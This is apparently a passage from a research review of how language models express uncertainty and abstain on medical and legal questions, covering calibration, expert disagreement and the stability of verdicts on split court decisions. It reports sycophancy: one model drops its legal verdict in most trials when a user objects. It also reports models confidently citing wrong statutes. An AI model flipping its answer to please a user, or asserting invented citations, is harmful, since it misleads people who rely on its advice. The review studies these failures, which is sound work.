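GPT-5 was slightly underconfident in the first test, by 2 points without a warning and 4 points with the strongest warning. The 2-point gap could be due to chance. The other four models were overconfident throughout, and the strongest warning lowered mean confidence by at most about 4 points.

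The paper treats this steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty. That seems harsh, because the warnings were untrue. Nothing had been removed from the exam questions, and a doctor who saw such a warning above one could reasonably ignore it.

Removing the right option is a better test, and every model abstained on fewer than 40% of the questions. GPT-5 was the most accurate model in the first test but abstained only half as often as GPT-4o. However, GPT-5's stated confidence did provide some warning. It fell by 12 points when the right option was missing, compared with 5 points for GPT-4o, while the confidence of the two small open models rose. Only about 23% of GPT-5's wrong picks had a confidence above 80%, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's.

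Llama's figures may be unreliable. Its reported abstentions and wrong answers add up to only 95% of the questions, and its reported rate of high-confidence errors (82.8%) is higher than its total error rate (79.8%).

### How the wording of the abstain option matters

The option that Tahermazandarani and colleagues offered was not quite true either, because the questions still had enough information to determine the answer, even though it was missing from the list. A model that worked out the right answer would have had no accurate option to choose.

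*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording of an abstention option affects how often models choose it. The study gave 17 models three sets of medical questions, replacing the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On difficult cases from the medical journal JAMA, GPT-5.2 abstained about 50% of the time with "None of the Above", 25% with "I don't know" and 20% with "I need assistance". Each list also contained three wrong diagnoses, so choosing at random would have produced an abstention rate of 25%.

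Guo and colleagues interpret the drop as reluctance to admit uncertainty. But the three options don't mean the same thing. Someone who knows the diagnosis and doesn't see it listed can truthfully answer "none of the above" but not "I don't know". This may explain part of the drop, though it doesn't justify choosing a wrong diagnosis.

Adding plausible wrong options made abstention even rarer. With each extra option, GPT-5.2's abstention rate fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy. Asking models to reason step by step helped a little, raising abstention by an average of 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on the question set.

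*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to both law and medicine, replacing the right option in general-knowledge exam questions with a statement that none of the options is correct.

| Model | Law, original | Law, right option replaced | Medicine, original | Medicine, right option replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 51.8% | 91.7% | 62.7% |
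| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.6% | 46.4% | 90.1% | 70.7% |

Both models lost more accuracy in law, even as a share of their original scores. Weaker legal knowledge may be the reason, since a model that cannot identify the correct answer is less likely to detect that it is missing.

An even simpler test is to hide the question. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the right answer, added an "I abstain" option and described abstaining as a decision with clinical consequences. Leading models rarely abstained even when they could see only the options. Models can sometimes guess the right answer from the options alone because exam writers leave clues, but such clues are not a sound basis for choosing a treatment. Molfetta and colleagues found that when the right answer was in the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 52% of the medical questions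 and 65% of the legal ones right without seeing the question.

### Questions with missing facts

Clinicians face missing facts more often than missing answer options. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had a language model find and delete the details needed to answer each medical question. They then ran the original and shortened questions with and without an abstain option.

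They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. The researchers set aside 30% of the questions to find a threshold *q̂* at which the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. In one version of the method, the set is

$$C = \{k : 1 - p_k \le \hat{q}\}$$

where *p_k* is the token probability of option *k*. The antibiotic example had probabilities of 59%, 36%, 3% and 2%. With a threshold of 0.7, the set would contain nitrofurantoin and cefalexin, and the model's uncertainty would be 2. A set with one drug would mean high confidence.

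Offering an abstain option generally increased uncertainty much more than deleting key facts did, although GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions. The models thus seemed to respond more to the option itself than to the missing facts. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because an extra option can enlarge the set by itself, and a model may be able to answer a shortened question from the remaining clues.

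In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, whose title uses doctors' term for settling on a diagnosis too early, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested whether the problem also occurs without a list of options. They first removed the right answer from half of about 1,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other models picked one of the remaining options in 53% to 82% of the altered questions, although the prompt allowed them to abstain.

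They also used 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. When physicians had judged that a good answer needed more context and nothing suggested an emergency, the models gave specific guidance too early in 73% to 96% of conversations. For example, when a patient described recurring hand tremors with almost no other details, Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail and gave interim advice. When context was missing but there were signs of urgency, the rate was 5% to 36%.

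The list of options therefore can't be the whole explanation. But language models did the grading, and whether a list of possible causes is premature or helpful is partly a matter of taste.

A prompt that told models to abstain, ask for details or refer urgent cases reduced wrong picks on the multiple-choice questions from about 70% to 48%. Four of the five models lost only about 1 point of accuracy on questions that still had a right answer. Grok 3 improved most, with wrong picks on the American questions falling from 75% to 29%, but it also lost more accuracy on the answerable ones. The prompt helped less in the health conversations, where premature answers fell by 4 to 8 points.

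### Predicting whether an answer is known

Researchers can test whether a model can judge its own knowledge by asking it to predict whether it will answer a question correctly, then comparing the prediction with the result. Kadavath and colleagues did this early on in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They used P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that a proposed answer is correct, and also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any particular answer.

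The models were good at predicting P(IK), the probability that they knew the answer, on familiar kinds of questions. This skill partly carried over to new kinds, but calibration there was poor. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint to a mathematics problem, so it reflected the information available to the model and not just the topic of the question.

A model may use different processes to judge whether it knows something and to recall it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues in which the mechanism for recognizing a known person or thing appeared to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about it. If so, a model could recognize a name and answer confidently without having the fact the user wants. This would fit the behavior of the legal models that kept attributing opinions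 to famous judges who hadn't written them.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was still overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task, although most separated successes from failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at separating the two, except among Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed.

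The researchers also let models decide whether to attempt tasks when failure was costly. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Telling a model to be careful may not be enough if it still overestimates its chance of success.

Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience, which subtracts points for wrong answers, test whether models decline obscure questions. They can't show whether a model would have answered the declined questions incorrectly. Finding out would require a second run in which the model has to answer every question.

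### Statutes, rulings and repealed laws

Less-documented legal systems contain much that models are unlikely to have learned well. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) used questions from Taiwan's bar exam. For each of the 118 civil-law questions, Liao asked four models to name up to three statutory provisions that might govern the case. In another test, Liao asked the models to recite provisions and told them to say so if they didn't remember the text.

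Liao also had the models answer the exam questions with reasoning but didn't ask for citations. A second version of this prompt added a sentence saying that a model unsure of the exact article number could reason without giving one.

| Model | Named the right provision | Admitted uncertainty when reciting | Cited an article, ordinary prompt | Cited an article, with the extra sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
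| Gemma 4 31B | 6.8% | 9.3% | 70.7% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1% | 92.4% | 79.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8% | 100% | 89.7% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 42.4% | 10.2% | 96.4% | 57.3% |

Gemma and GPT-4o mini were equally poor at naming the right provision, but when asked to recite one, Gemma expressed uncertainty 9% of the time and GPT-4o mini every time. The tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that expressing uncertainty depends more on how a model tends to respond than on its knowledge.

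The extra sentence nearly eliminated article citations in three models and changed their accuracy by less than 1 point. Qwen, which had the best knowledge of the statutes, kept the most citations. This suggests some connection between a model's knowledge and how often it cites articles, but Liao did not check whether the citations that disappeared were the wrong ones.

Repeating a question and comparing the legal provisions cited each time could expose some of these errors. On one inheritance question, Gemma chose the right option in all five runs but cited 11 different provisions in total, and never the correct one, Article 1146. In seven of the ten possible pairs of runs, the two answers had no provision in common.

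*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, without internet access, on 1,042 questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 58% to 91%. Only one model answered correctly when asked about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling. The paper attributes this to the ruling coming after the models' training, but some of the models, such as GPT-5.4, are much newer than the ruling, so they may have missed it because it is obscure.

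All 15 models also missed a question whose answer was "none" and another whose answer was "both". Two more questions depended on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include. Only one model got one of them right, and none got the other right. But the multiple-choice questions offered no way to abstain, so these failures don't show whether the models could have recognized that they lacked the answer.

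Only about half of the legal provisions that models cited in the written answers were correct. The prompt required a citation there, too. Liao's result suggests that allowing models to omit the citation might have prevented many of the false ones, though Manrique and colleagues didn't test this.

A model can also fail to notice that a law is no longer in force. Molfetta and colleagues wrote 1,127 questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for instance by repealing it or making it obsolete. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% when given the relevant documents. When the researchers altered the documents to mislead it, for example by changing dates, its accuracy fell to 14.0%, although the prompt allowed it to disregard misleading material. This means that on more than half of the questions, the model answered correctly from memory but incorrectly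 with the altered documents. Its accuracy on American medical exam questions fell by more, from 86.9% from memory to 18.8% with misleading context.

Few of these tests isolate rules that changed after a model's training. The Colombian benchmark has one clear example, and the audit of Indian contract law has ten cases on an amendment that was already several years old. Economic questions about events after the training cutoff suit this purpose better.

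### Picking an option and knowing one's limits

A model can pick a wrong option when no right one is offered and still assign probabilities that help detect the missing answer. Among the decision models in Demir's study, Perplexity's pplx-decider picked a holding in 56.5% of the items without a right one, nearly twice as often as Jev. Yet pplx-decider's probability for "none" separated items with and without a right holding better than any other decision model's, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.78 for Jev.

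The model had useful information about missing holdings but rarely gave "none" the highest probability. With no change to its knowledge, it could detect 57.7% of the missing holdings instead of 43.5% by abstaining at a lower probability of "none". Its false abstentions would rise only from 1.8% to 4.2%.

Exams encourage guessing when a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank one. Demir cites Kalai and colleagues, who argue that training and evaluation reward models for guessing. A model that has learned to guess may keep picking options even as its confidence falls, as GPT-5 did on the altered medical questions.

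But exam habits can't explain everything, because in some cases the models' confidence was itself too high. GPT-6 Luna stated 91% confidence in its wrong picks, and Barkan and colleagues found inflated predictions even when models could decline a task.

Abstaining too often is also an error. Jev had the lowest rate of wrong picks among the ten main models, but it rejected or failed to find the right holding in one of every four items that contained it. Demir also tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after training it on labelled examples. Before training, it picked a wrong holding in only 22% of the items without a right one, the lowest rate in the study, but it also abstained on 58% of the items that had a right holding. Its overall accuracy was 44%. After training, wrong picks rose to 38%, but false abstentions fell to 7% and accuracy rose to 75%.

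The untrained version would score higher on a test that contains only unanswerable questions. The answer-removal test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues has this limitation, because a model that always chose "insufficient information" would get a perfect score.

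## What confidence should track when experts disagree

The tests described so far have an answer key. Even the questions from which Demir removed the right holding had a correct answer, "none". But people also ask unsettled questions, on which well-informed experts disagree. For these questions, the rule that 80% of answers given at 80% confidence should be right has no clear meaning until someone decides what counts as right.

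When experts disagree, evaluators can compare a model's confidence with the eventual ruling or result, or with the share of experts who hold each view. They can also check whether the model says that the question is open.

Ronald Dworkin's *No Right Answer?* (1978), a work of legal philosophy, gives an example that helps compare them. A statute makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and few of the legislators considered the question when they voted. To put a number on the disagreement, suppose a randomly chosen judge would have a two-thirds chance of favoring Tom.

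### The eventual ruling

The eventual ruling is a sensible target if a court will actually decide the case, if the client mainly wants to know who will win, and if it is clear which decision counts. All three hold if Tom's case goes to a single judge whose decision is final. The expected Brier scores of a model that gives Tom a 95% chance and one that gives him 67% are

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1-0.95)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.95)^2 \approx 0.30$$

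$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1-0.67)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.67)^2 \approx 0.22$$

A lower score is better, so the model that gives 67% does best. Its remaining 0.22 comes from disagreement among judges, and only information about the judge who will hear the case could reduce it.

What confidence should track is less clear when several courts could decide a case. At the European Court of Human Rights, a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases first, and a few go on to a Grand Chamber of 17, which can reach a different result. If Tom's case went to courts of these sizes and each judge voted independently, the same division of opinion among judges would produce quite different odds in each court.

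| Who decides | Chance that Tom wins | Expected Brier score at 67% | Expected Brier score at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 67% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Majority of 7 judges | 83% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Majority of 17 judges | 92% | 0.14 | 0.07 |

A forecast of 95% was badly overconfident for one judge, but it is the better forecast for both larger courts, even though the judges are just as divided. Real judges hear the same arguments and discuss the case with each other, so the odds would probably rise less than this. Even so, a model can be well calibrated about rulings and still give a client the false impression that nearly all judges agree.

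### Outcomes that depend on procedure

Many disputes never get a final ruling. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, point out that a settled case has no court outcome, and that nobody knows what a higher court would have done with a judgment the parties didn't appeal. Leaving such cases out doesn't solve the problem, because parties don't settle or appeal at random.

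The term *label indeterminacy* comes from *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025), a study of patients' recovery after cardiac arrest. A label (the recorded outcome from which a model learns) is indeterminate when the true outcome is unknowable and every way of estimating it rests on assumptions that nobody can check. For example, if doctors withdraw life support, the patient dies, and no one can find out whether the patient would have recovered. Models trained on different estimates performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes but could differ drastically on the others, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem.

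Steging and Zbiegień tested the effect in law with 6,093 human rights cases about the right to a fair trial. They treated the Grand Chamber's decisions as the truth and the 5,902 Chamber decisions as indeterminate. They trained a text classifier using each of nine ways of handling the Chamber cases, such as trusting the Chamber's ruling, averaging the judges' votes or keeping only unanimous decisions. For one ordinary Chamber case, the predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 when one judge's vote for a violation was enough to label a training case a violation, and 0.02 when the training data included only the unanimous Chamber cases.

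Some of that spread may come from weak models. On the 34 Grand Chamber cases in the test, the correlation between predicted and actual rulings was at most 0.23, and the classifier was much simpler than a current chatbot. But *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) found a similar problem in predictions of whether defendants will appear in court, which nobody can observe for those who stay in jail. How researchers handled the jailed defendants' unknown outcomes affected results at least as much as their choice of model.

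### Whether the law has an answer

Label indeterminacy is a gap in the record, and it can affect a case even when the law is clear. Legal philosophers separately dispute whether the law itself always provides an answer.

The American legal realists held that in most cases people actually litigate, the legitimate legal reasons can justify more than one decision, though not just any decision (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*). Leiter (2009) takes their claim to be about most of the cases that reach appellate review. These cases are unusual, since people rarely pay to appeal a point that nobody disputes. Even if the realists are right, then, most everyday legal questions, such as when a filing is due, could still have definite answers.

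Dworkin replied that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer. People disagree about whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, but he either did or didn't. In Dworkin's view, Tom's contract is likewise either valid or invalid, even if nobody can prove which. It is valid if the best justification of the settled law supports its validity more than its invalidity. A justification is better if it accounts for more of the settled law. If two do this equally well, the better one is the one that is superior as political morality. Dworkin accepted that ties were possible but thought they would be "so rare as to be exotic" in a developed legal system.

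One objection is that the law could recognize a third kind of contract, neither valid nor invalid, which a judge would be free to enforce or not. Dworkin agreed that a legal system could work this way, but argued that lawyers in ours treat "not valid" as simply the negation of "valid". The University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (2024) criticizes this step as an attempt to constrain Dworkin's opponents through a narrow definition of negation.

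A deeper objection is that the theory depends on most evaluative questions having right answers, as Guest (2016) explains in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*. A reader who doubts that one political morality can be truly better than another has little reason to think that political morality can break ties in the law. Neither side can settle the question with examples. Dworkin noted that every reported case comes with an opinion arguing that one party has the better case, so lawyers will dispute any supposed tie.

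If Dworkin is right, a model's 67% can be the probability that Tom's contract is valid. The uncertainty is then about a fact, like uncertainty about Richard III, and a court that rules for Tim may be mistaken. But since no one can demonstrate the fact, researchers still can't measure calibration against it. If the realists are right about this case, there is no such fact, and the 67% can describe only what judges will do or think. Under either theory, a model can truthfully state that judges disagree, but stating that the question has no right answer assumes that the realists are right.

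### The share of experts

Instead of waiting for a ruling, one can compare confidence with the share of experts who hold each view. The Brier score still works if the outcome is the opinion of an expert picked at random. This assumes that one can identify the relevant experts, that they answer independently, and that their disagreement reflects reasonable differences in judgment. This approach suits a patient who wants to know whether a second doctor would recommend the same operation. The shares can also come from the votes on a divided court or from regular polls of economists.

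Medical schools have used a version of this target for decades in script concordance tests, which researchers have since also given to language models. In one example from Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2013), in *Script concordance testing*, a 58-year-old woman has had attacks of vertigo for two weeks. The student is considering a common inner-ear disorder and learns that the attacks last 30 minutes. The student then rates the effect on the diagnosis from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) to +2 (certain or almost certain), where 0 means no effect. A panel of experienced doctors has answered the same question, and the credit for answer *k* is

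$$\text{credit}_k = \frac{n_k}{\max_j n_j}$$

where *n_k* is the number of panel members who chose it. If six of ten doctors chose −1, three chose −2 and one chose 0, these answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17. The other two earn nothing. The partial credit reflects the idea that a minority answer may be a different but clinically valuable interpretation.

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommends panels of 10 to 20 doctors and explains that questions that divide the panel moderately are better at separating experienced from inexperienced examinees than questions on which everyone agrees. When the panel's opinions are scattered too widely, however, the question adds mostly noise, and test designers usually drop it. The finished tests therefore leave out many of the most contested questions.

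The rule also does little to measure confidence. The most popular answer earns full credit whether six of ten doctors chose it or all ten did, and the student never has to say how divided the panel was. With votes of 6, 3 and 1, a randomly chosen panel member would earn 0.77 on average, while a model that always guessed the most popular answer would earn 1. A model could therefore outscore the experts without giving any sign that they disagree. A better way to test the share target would be to ask the model for the percentages and compare them with the panel's 60%, 30% and 10%.

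### Criticisms of panel scoring

A divided panel may include experts who are wrong. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* (Duggan and Charlin, 2012) describes a question about a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung. Students had to judge whether a chest X-ray showing areas of collapse made a ventilation-perfusion scan more or less useful. The panel was split, but a later review found that some members were unaware both that such an X-ray finding makes the scan less accurate and that a CT scan had become the local standard in this situation. The scoring rule would have given up to 0.87 of a mark to unacceptable answers, so the examiners left the question out.

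The share target fails most clearly here, because a model that reproduced the panel's split would have misinformed the patient. Duggan and Charlin attribute such mistakes partly to specialization, since a doctor can be expert in one area and out of date in another. The panel's split therefore depends on which doctors are on it.

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, concluded that this kind of scoring "cannot be recommended". They found logical inconsistencies in the scoring key and objected that reliability studies had generally ignored how much results would vary with a different panel. In their reanalysis of one exam, a student who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the real examinees.

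That exam had a panel of only eight doctors. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, repeated the analysis on three exams with at least 15 panel members each. Answering 0 to every question scored 52% to 53%, below the examinees' averages of 59% to 68% but well above the 36% to 43% from random guessing. On one exam, it matched the medical students' average. Removing most of the questions whose most popular answer was 0 made this strategy much less effective, but those questions test whether a doctor can recognize irrelevant information.

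Evidence on whether script concordance scores measure clinical ability is mixed. Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students*, compared the tests with ordinary exams taken by about 520 students in Lille. In cardiology, 91% of the students who passed the ordinary exam reached the pass mark on the concordance questions, and so did 91% of those who failed it. But there were only three cases per subject, and the students knew the results wouldn't count. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, asked 209 students to explain their answers and found that nearly all who earned credit had reasoned as the panel did. This suggests the students weren't just guessing, but it can't show that the panel was right.

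It is also unclear how much the partial credit adds. *The psychometric properties of five scoring methods* (Bland, Kreiter and Gordon, 2005) compared it with methods that accept a single best answer and found few differences in how well the scores performed statistically.

### Saying that the question is open

Suppose Tom asks a chatbot about his contract dispute and it gives him a 67% chance of winning. That number is well calibrated for a single judge, but Tom can't tell from it that the law is unsettled. A model with incomplete knowledge of a settled rule, or without a key fact, could give the same number, and its expected Brier score would also be 0.22 if the probability really was two thirds. But if the judges are divided, looking up the rule or adding details won't help Tom, and he might do better to settle the case.

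For this reason, a model should also report whether the question is settled. This assumes that someone can determine that without answering the question, for example by finding conflicting rulings or medical guidelines. Reporting it is especially useful before people commit to a decision. If Tom and Tim learn that judges disagree about Sunday contracts, they can avoid the issue by signing on Monday.

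Researchers could measure calibration here too. Experts should disagree on 80% of the questions that a model rates as 80% likely to be unsettled. Researchers would first have to decide how much disagreement makes a question unsettled, since a single dissenter on a panel of 15 may have misread the question. They would also need to include settled questions, as in tests of abstention.

Knowing only whether a question is open or settled is not enough when someone has to act. A judge can't decline to rule on Tom's contract because the law is unclear, and a patient with a serious illness may have to choose a treatment before the experts agree. "Open" also covers both an even split and a split of nine to one, and a client might act very differently in the two cases. Nor does disagreement always mean a question is open. The panel was divided on the lung scan even though the medical evidence had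 settled the point. Tom needs to hear that judges disagree about Sunday contracts and that about two thirds of them would probably side with him, along with the reasons on each side.

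## Unsettled law

A legal question can be open for several reasons. Judges may disagree about it, as when a panel of three splits 2–1. Courts may have given conflicting answers. The United States has 13 federal courts of appeals, and the same federal statute can mean one thing in California and another in Texas until the Supreme Court resolves the conflict. A rule may depend on a vague standard, such as whether someone took "reasonable" care. And a new statute may raise questions that no court has yet answered.

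Most of the evidence on how models handle unsettled legal questions comes from split decisions, because the published opinions show that competent judges disagreed. Some of these questions are no longer open, because a 2–1 decision is still a precedent that later panels of the same court generally have to follow.

### Five hundred split decisions

For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 federal appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented. They left out very long decisions, cases that depended on state law, and very short decisions, which tend to be decided on procedure. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. It also changed the names of people and companies, because the original opinions were almost certainly in other models' training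 data. The researchers instructed o1 to make both sides equally strong and give no hint of who had won.

The researchers then asked three models which party should prevail, repeating each question 20 times in identical words. They set the models' randomness to zero, so in principle all 20 answers should have been the same. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed.

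| Model | Questions with at least one changed answer | Agreement with the court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

o1 itself was also tested on 50 of the questions, and it changed its answer on 14. Its randomness can't be set to zero, so some variation was to be expected.

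Nobody outside the companies knows why the other three models varied at all. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suspect tiny numerical differences between the servers that handle each request. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only different weightings of the arguments. In one case about commercial speech, the legal test was whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models answered yes in some runs and no in others.

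Human judges aren't allowed to decide this way. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models' behavior to a case in which Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge for settling a custody dispute with a coin toss.

### Why a steady answer proves little

Claude was the most consistent of the three models, giving the same answer all 20 times on 89% of the questions. But it agreed with the courts no more often than GPT-4o, whose answers varied on four times as many questions. If confidence were measured by agreement across runs, Claude's confidence would average about 95% or more, roughly 40 percentage points above its accuracy.

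Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini slightly worse. Their margin of error of about 1 point assumes that each model's 10,000 answers are independent, but the 20 answers to each question are mostly repeats. With 500 questions, a margin of about 4 points is more realistic, which makes all three models hard to distinguish from chance.

The ruling may be the wrong standard for a question that split the judges two to one. But a model that gives the same answer every time doesn't reflect that split either.

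Setting the randomness to zero also makes consistent answers less informative. The model then picks the most likely next word at each step, so even a slightly higher probability for one party can produce the same verdict 20 times. The ultrasound study by Han and colleagues kept some randomness, which better shows how a model's possible answers are spread.

Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner recommends checking high-stakes legal advice across several systems. But on the split decisions, pairs of models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, much more often than any of them agreed with the court. The summaries may have tilted some questions towards one side, or similar training may have given the models similar leanings, and either way a second model's agreement would add little.

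Unstable answers are not a reliable warning either. All three models gave unstable answers to only 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance, and the correlations between the models' stability were below 0.2. Most of the instability was therefore specific to individual models and is little guide to how hard the question was. The study also included no unanimous decisions, so it can't show whether models' answers are less stable when judges disagree.

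All these models are now old, and the summaries left out most of what the judges had read. The researchers measured how stable the models' verdicts were but did not ask the models how confident they were. A model that gave the same verdict 20 times might still have put its chance of being right at 55% if asked. In the final prompt, the researchers also asked which party should prevail, so a model had little opportunity to answer that the case was too close to call.

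### Consistency on settled rules

When a rule is clear, consistency is more reassuring. In an April 2026 lecture, the legal scholar Eric Posner described an experiment on choice of law, the part of law that determines which place's law governs a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes. The AI models applied the rules consistently and without error, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

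An earlier experiment in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) suggests why. It gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had considered in a previous study. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision conflict with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of GPT-4o and of law students, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

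Such consistency also stops being useful in some choice-of-law cases. Under an older American rule, courts apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred. Many courts now ask which place has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a test that critics say gives judges too much discretion, according to a post on the blog Conflict of Laws by researchers who designed a separate experiment with federal judges. A model that picks the same place every time is probably applying the older rule correctly, but under the newer test it might just be repeating one of several defensible answers, as Claude did on the split decisions.

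A client who sees only a firm answer can't tell these situations apart. Posner thinks models are good at finding patterns across similar cases but still wants a human to decide close calls, so that people can argue with the decision.

### How easily arguments change the result

A good judge should be open to persuasion by either side without simply siding with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how models manage this on 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

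Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, acted as judges, and three of the advocate models were among them. Each judge read the facts and one argument per side, written by different advocates, and named a winner. Because every advocate argued for each side about equally often, a judge that ignored the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. The researchers measured the departure from that as

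$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates in *n* trials against each other. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, *p* is 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when the same advocate always wins.

Every judge was persuadable to some degree. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of trials, depending on the judge, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were among the less persuadable judges, but the strongest advocate still beat the weakest in 66% to 79% of their trials.

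"Stronger" here means more persuasive to models. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in 100, barely more than chance. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the models did. GPT-4o's arguments persuaded the models least, but neither graduate ranked them last, so some of what swayed the models may not matter to lawyers.

Low persuadability can mean that a judge has formed its own view of the case or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To distinguish between these explanations, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In another test, they gave each judge only an argument against its initial verdict, both in a fresh prompt and as a reply in the same conversation.

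| Judge | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Usual verdict without arguments | Verdict changed by one-sided argument, fresh prompt | Verdict changed by one-sided argument, same conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 92% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 93% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 97% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24% | 88% | 74% | 46% |
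| Magistral Small | 38% | 71% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 72% | 82% | 77% |

Reversing the order of the two sides' arguments changed GPT-5 nano's verdict in 58% of trials, close to the 50% expected if each verdict were a coin toss. Although it had looked like one of the least persuadable judges when given both sides' arguments, it evidently had trouble telling which was better.

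The effect of order is less clear for the best models. When shown no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time. A model that varies this much would give different verdicts in about 8% to 15% of pairs of runs regardless of order, so the 11% observed for Gemini may have nothing to do with order. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the equivalent range is only 3% to 6%, well below the 18% that Suttle and Lillis observed.

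The last column matters most for ordinary users, who usually present only their own side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its verdict 89% of the time when the opposing argument came in a fresh prompt, but abandoned it in more than half the trials when the same kind of argument came as a user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own, but that confidence evidently doesn't always last when a user objects. A tenant who argues with Claude's first answer could get the opposite advice, although neither the law nor the facts have changed.

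With only 15 cases, the exact percentages might be quite different on another set of disputes.

### The ordinary meaning of words

Many legal disputes depend on the meaning of a single word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the question was whether a contractor's installation of an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. American courts often read such words as ordinary speakers would understand them. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and described the result in a published opinion, though the issue did not determine the outcome.

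For these questions, the share of people who hold each view is a natural target for a model's confidence, because the legal test depends on how people understand the word. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Prompting from the bench*, using 138 insurance scenarios. In an earlier study, more than 1,300 English speakers in the United States had judged whether the policy covered the loss, with about 30 answers per scenario. Purushothama's team gave the same scenarios to 15 models and phrased each question in nine ways, such as asking whether the contractor was covered, whether he was not covered, or whether the model disagreed that he was covered.

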